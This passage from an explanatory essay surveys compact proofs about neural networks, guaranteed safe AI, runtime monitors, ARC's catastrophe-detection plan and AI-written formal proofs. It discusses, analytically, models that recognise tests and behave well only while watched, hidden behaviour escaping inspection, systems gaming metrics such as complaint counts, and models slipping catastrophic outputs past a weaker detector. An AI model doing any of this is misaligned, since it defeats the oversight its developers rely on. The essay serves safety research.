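A typical max-of-four network is wrong on about 13,000 of the 16.8 million sequences. The cubic proof guarantees an accuracy of 95.3%, so it leaves about 790,000 sequences uncovered, even though the network is right on more than 98% of them.

The difference grows with repeated use. If someone enters 100 random sequences, the guaranteed chance that every answer is right is 0.953¹⁰⁰, or 0.8%, while the true chance is about 92%.

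Both percentages assume that every sequence is equally likely. Someone who wants the network to fail can look for one of the 13,000 bad sequences and enter it every time. The network's accuracy is then 0%, although the 95.3% bound is still valid for random sequences. Even a user with no hostile intent will probably see more errors than average if they mostly compare nearly equal numbers.

Filan pointed out to Gross that average accuracy is the wrong measure if the worry is a small chance of something terrible. Gross replied that researchers can adapt the proofs by changing how much weight each group of inputs gets. The same strategy can therefore address claims such as "no bad input exists" or "there are at most n bad inputs", though the bounds may be much worse. For the max-of-four networks, the cubic proof gives an upper bound of about 790,000 bad inputs. If all the weight goes to sequences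 that the proof doesn't cover, the guaranteed accuracy is 0%.

### Does it help to know which inputs are covered?

The cubic proof also identifies the sequences it covers. Its checks amount to a table of results, so before the network answers, a program can look up whether the proof covers a given sequence.

A developer could use the network only for covered sequences and send the rest to a slower, more reliable method. Every answer from the network would then be provably right, even if an attacker chose the sequences. About 4.7% of random sequences would need the slower method. An attacker could slow the system down by sending only uncovered sequences, but this would not make its answers wrong.

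Sending inputs that the proof doesn't cover to a fallback repairs the guarantee, but it requires a quick test for coverage, a reliable fallback, and a proof that covers most of the inputs people use. The max-of-four task meets all these conditions, but its fallback is one line of ordinary code, which makes the network unnecessary. For a language model, a vacuous bound covers no inputs, so the fallback would have to handle all of them. Local certificates cover such a small region around each tested input that almost every new input would also go to the fallback.

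### Defining "safe"

The max-of-four proofs can measure accuracy because everyone agrees on which of four numbers is largest, but "safe" has no comparable definition. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that should never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world, so a formal definition would need a detailed model of that world. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm.

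Another option is to require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful. This avoids some of the modelling, but someone then has to read the chatbot's beliefs from its activations. Doing this requires an explanation of the network, and that explanation has its own error term.

Developers could instead use a sign of harm that is easier to measure, such as the number of user complaints. A system trained to reduce complaints might learn to give better advice, or it might learn to discourage people from complaining. The second outcome would be an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A specification therefore has to be more accurate when a capable system is optimising for it than when people use it only to monitor the system.

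A network could also learn the specification from human judgements. But Dalrymple and colleagues note that most kinds of data don't uniquely determine people's preferences, even in unlimited amounts, and that the learned specification is usually not interpretable. A proof would then show only that one poorly understood network meets a specification given by another poorly understood network.

Narrower properties are easier to define. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials. Properties of a whole system can also be easier to define than properties of its parts. For example, engineers can define a collision between a car and a person, even though nobody has a formal definition of which images show a pedestrian.

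Even a perfect proof that a language model follows its explanation wouldn't show that the explanation describes safe behaviour. The proofs about small networks avoid this problem by comparing the network with a known rule or with another network.

### New inputs after deployment

A claim that a network behaves correctly on some share of inputs is only as reliable as the assumed input distribution. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a safety driver having to intervene. This suggests a low failure rate, but other people may drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them. Dalrymple and colleagues think developers should assume that conditions will change, partly because powerful AI systems will create new situations.

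A proof can allow for a limited change. If a share s of the new inputs comes from an unknown source and the rest follow the old distribution, then

new accuracy ≥ (1 − s) × old bound

If s is 10%, a bound of 95.3% falls to 85.8%. However, s is often unknown, and an attacker who controls all the inputs can raise s to 100%.

Errors in a model of the world can also build up over time. Suppose a proof shows that a system is safe for n steps according to the model, and the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that the real system will be safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.1%, this lower bound is 99% after 10 steps but only 37% after 1,000. The real probability may be higher, since many modelling errors are harmless, but the proof doesn't cover what happens when the model is wrong.

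### Dangerous behaviour in the unexplained part

Researchers usually judge an explanation by how well it accounts for a network's typical behaviour. Dangerous behaviour on one input in a million changes the network's average accuracy by at most 0.0001 percentage points, so an explanation could account for 99.99% of the network's performance and still omit that behaviour. A test on 10,000 random inputs would miss it 99% of the time.

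The problem is worse if a model can recognise a test, because it could then behave well only while someone is testing it. Dalrymple and colleagues also cite theoretical work showing that efficient inspection can fail to detect some deliberately hidden behaviour.

A sound proof handles hidden behaviour better than an average score does. Pessimal ablation sets the unexplained parts of the network to their most damaging values, so hidden behaviour of any kind can cause a failure only on inputs that the proof doesn't cover. An estimate that treats the unexplained parts as typical offers no such protection. However, the proof covers very few inputs when the error term is large.

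### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a way to get guarantees without necessarily explaining the network. Their approach, which they call guaranteed safe AI, has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model.

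If the verifier checks each output before anyone uses it, the network can remain a black box. One of their examples is an AI system that translates a program from one programming language into another. If the verifier proves that the two programs behave identically, the error term in any explanation of the network doesn't matter.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue, partly from history, that testing alone can't make us as confident in AI as we are in modern bridges. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the failure rate fell to below 0.4% per decade after engineers developed a deeper theory of structures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got around its safety measures within a day.

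They also reply to the objection that the world is too complicated to model. The most worrying scenarios involve an AI system that can reliably carry out complicated plans, which requires predicting the world well. If such a system is possible, so are accurate world models. But people might not be able to read or check these models, since the AI's own model might exist only in its weights.

### Can proofs apply to the physical world?

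Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof applies to a system of symbols, not to the world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They proved that certain bugs would not make the software fail, but nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so eliminating every software failure would still leave about 80% of the risk.

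The problem is greater for many of the threats that worry AI researchers. Dickson argues that predicting exactly how a new virus affects people would require simulating the virus and the human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A proof would also need data about the body's starting state, which nobody can yet measure in enough detail.

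*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Ammann, a co-author of the original proposal, argues that a world model has to be true but not exact. For example, a model can state that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. Such a model is called a sound overapproximation because it allows everything that can really happen and perhaps more. This approach resembles pessimal ablation, but it applies to the system's surroundings instead of the unexplained parts of a network.

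Ammann also proposes a runtime monitor, which compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a more cautious system if they disagree. In one design, an advanced controller operates a machine as long as a simpler controller could still bring it back to safety. The verifier then has to check only a few steps ahead. As with the table of covered sequences, the guarantee comes from detecting when to stop relying on the complicated system.

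These replies are convincing for machines with a limited range of actions. They also show that Dickson's virus example poses a harder problem than some of the actual proposals do, since a DNA synthesiser can use a list to block known pathogens without simulating anyone's body. But such a list wouldn't protect against a new pathogen, which is the case Dickson's simulation addresses.

The replies are weaker for systems that mainly interact with people. A critic commenting on Ammann's post asked how anyone could build a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI system must not exploit it. A model that allowed for every possible human reaction would be sound, but a verifier using it could hardly prove that any message was safe. The guarantee would be vacuous for much the same reason as the bounds on large networks.

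Runtime monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the world model and the monitor checks whether that model still fits. This answers an objection in another comment, which supports monitoring but argues that a real guarantee would make it pointless. The stronger objection is that a monitor may detect a problem too late. If an AI system gives away dangerous information, for example, switching to a more cautious system doesn't undo the harm.

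### How far could compact proofs go?

When nobody can define or check safe outputs, a guarantee has to be about the network itself. The compact proofs of Gross and colleagues, which Jaburi presented in a seminar series on guaranteed safe AI, show what such a guarantee could look like. Gross told Filan that the project began as an attempt to prove things about networks, but became a way of measuring explanations because the proofs were so hard to get.

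Filan suggested combining proof with sampling. The verifier would calculate randomly chosen entries in a table of error terms instead of the whole table. If 300 random entries are all small, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the entries are large. In a 64-by-64 table, about 40 entries could still be large. The method could therefore help put an upper limit on the share of inputs with errors, but it could not prove that no input has one.

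Gross thought this was a great approach and was looking for someone to work on it. One difficulty is that different paths through a network can share the same matrices, so their errors may not be independent. Gross sees ARC's estimates similarly, as proofs about the structured parts of a network combined with statistical assumptions about the rest, but says ARC doesn't describe its work this way.

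The verifier picks the entries at random after training ends, so the 95% confidence holds even if someone chose the weights to mislead the verifier. An estimate that instead assumes the weights behave randomly lacks this guarantee.

### Training against an estimated catastrophe

ARC wants to use estimates during training. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC outlines a plan with a model M, a distribution of inputs D, and a catastrophe detector C. The detector examines an output and returns 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. It might consist of several language models that investigate the output together. The probability of catastrophe is

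p = average of C(M(x)) over inputs x from D

One part of training changes D to make p as high as possible, which finds the inputs most likely to cause a catastrophe. The other part changes M to make p as low as possible.

ARC acknowledges two main problems. If M is more capable than the detector C, M may find catastrophic outputs that C classifies as harmless. Even with a perfect detector, p may be too small to measure by sampling. ARC thinks its research can address both problems, and its search for mechanistic estimates that match sampling is aimed at the second.

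Suppose the detector returns 1 only if three conditions are all true, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability p of returning 1 is 10⁻¹⁸. Observing a 1 directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating the three probabilities separately would take about three million.

This method works only if the conditions are independent. If meeting the first condition raised the probability of each of the others to one in ten, p would be about 10⁻⁸, ten billion times higher, even though the three separate estimates would still be correct. ARC therefore wants an explanation of the model's structure that captures such dependencies.

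If the method worked, it could make catastrophic behaviour much rarer than testing could confirm. ARC hopes that building the explanation would take about as much computation as training the model. That would roughly double the total computation, which ARC considers a small increase if it avoids catastrophe.

But even an accurate estimate could leave dangerous behaviour in place. A model might misbehave only in circumstances too improbable under D for the training to act on. Changing D could expose this behaviour, but only if the search finds those circumstances.

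*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* allows ordinary sampling to describe the input data, on the grounds that nothing has optimised the data to deceive anyone. This becomes less true as models read more text from other models, either directly or through documents and web pages. Samples can still show what such text is usually like, but they could miss rare messages that a capable system designed to cause a failure.

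Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, thinks the complete plan will almost certainly fail. ARC's researchers are more optimistic but don't deny that the obstacles are serious. ARC doesn't yet have a general method for estimating p in a trained network, so nobody can test the plan as a whole.

### What AI-written proofs change

AI systems have recently made some proofs take much less work to write. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Two of its authors, Gross and Agrawal, also worked on the compact proofs. The new proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (2026).

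The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to try to make it crash. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that 239 test programs would pass on every input under 64 megabytes, using a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux. Interpretability researchers would like to take the same step from samples to all inputs. The work took a few weeks, and a proof-checking program called Rocq verified the results. The proofs rule out crashes, memory errors and failed checks, but not other bugs.

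The proof checker lets us rely on this work without trusting Claude. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that a language model's tendency to make things up hardly matters here, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again.

However, a checker doesn't establish that the theorem means what people want it to mean. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that specifications and models are now the bottleneck. They write for a formal verification company, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but their examples support it. One AI system had to formalise the false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). It added the condition that x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false statement became provable.

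Tolmach and Klaus also cite a study in which the software accepted 89.5% of an AI system's formal statements, but only 60.5% faithfully expressed the original mathematics. In another study, AI-written models of real software systems scored nearly 100% for syntax but about 46% for agreement with the actual code. In such cases, a proof may be valid without applying to the software that people use.

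In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) recommends listing the properties that have been proved instead of calling software "formally verified". Proving properties of the compiled program, as Anthropic did, removes the need to trust the compiler, but people still have to trust the mathematical descriptions of the processor and the operating system.

For neural networks, AI systems that write proofs with little human effort could remove some of the obstacles described earlier, such as the need to design each proof by hand. A system could try many more ways of grouping inputs and limiting errors, and a checker could reject the unsound attempts. The system might also find patterns in error terms that people now call structureless.

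Faster proof writing can't make a proof shorter than the shortest one that exists. At a billion billion operations a second, brute force on sequences of 20 numbers would take about 10¹⁹ years. The cubic proof is fast because it uses structure in the network. If a network's error terms have no such structure, writing proofs faster won't help.

Software also has advantages over trained networks. Programmers write it for a purpose, and the existing tests gave Claude something definite to prove. When Claude found a bug, it could patch the code and prove the patched version correct. The closest equivalent for a network is to retrain it so that its noise is easier to bound.

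Verified software can still make AI systems safer by protecting the computers they run on and limiting what they can reach. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to produce such software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. A proof that a program never crashes doesn't limit what a language model running in that program can write.

### Uses that don't need a guarantee

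Approximate explanations are already useful for more modest purposes. For example, the bounds for the permutation networks helped Wu and colleagues compare two explanations and find gaps in their own. Gross described to Filan a similar way to find gaps with crosscoders, in which strong interactions among three or four features show researchers where they need a more detailed explanation. In general, Gross found nonlinear functions the hardest parts of a network to compress, so they deserve the most attention.

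An explanation can also help flag unusual inputs. A monitor could compare the network with its idealised model on each input and alert someone when the difference is large. However, false alarms can greatly outnumber real ones. Suppose one input in 10,000 is dangerous, and the monitor flags 90% of the dangerous inputs and 1% of the harmless ones. Among a million inputs, it will flag 90 dangerous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged inputs will be dangerous. The monitor may still be worthwhile if a second, more demanding check can examine the flagged inputs. It won't detect dangerous behaviour that the network produces through its usual mechanism, because the idealised model will then behave the same way.

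An explanation can be one piece of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists formal verification alongside other kinds of evidence, such as expert judgement. Its criteria for judging a proof include whether the proof is sound, whether its assumptions are traceable, and how well the verified model corresponds to the real system. How well a proof about an idealised model meets the last criterion depends on the error term.

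Several imperfect checks can together catch much more than any one of them. If three independent checks each miss 10% of dangerous behaviour, only 0.1% will get past all three. But checks on the same network are rarely independent. If all three rely on the same sparse autoencoder, they may all miss anything it fails to represent, and the combined miss rate could be close to 10%. A safety case that uses an approximate explanation therefore also needs safeguards that don't depend on it, such as limits on what the system can access.
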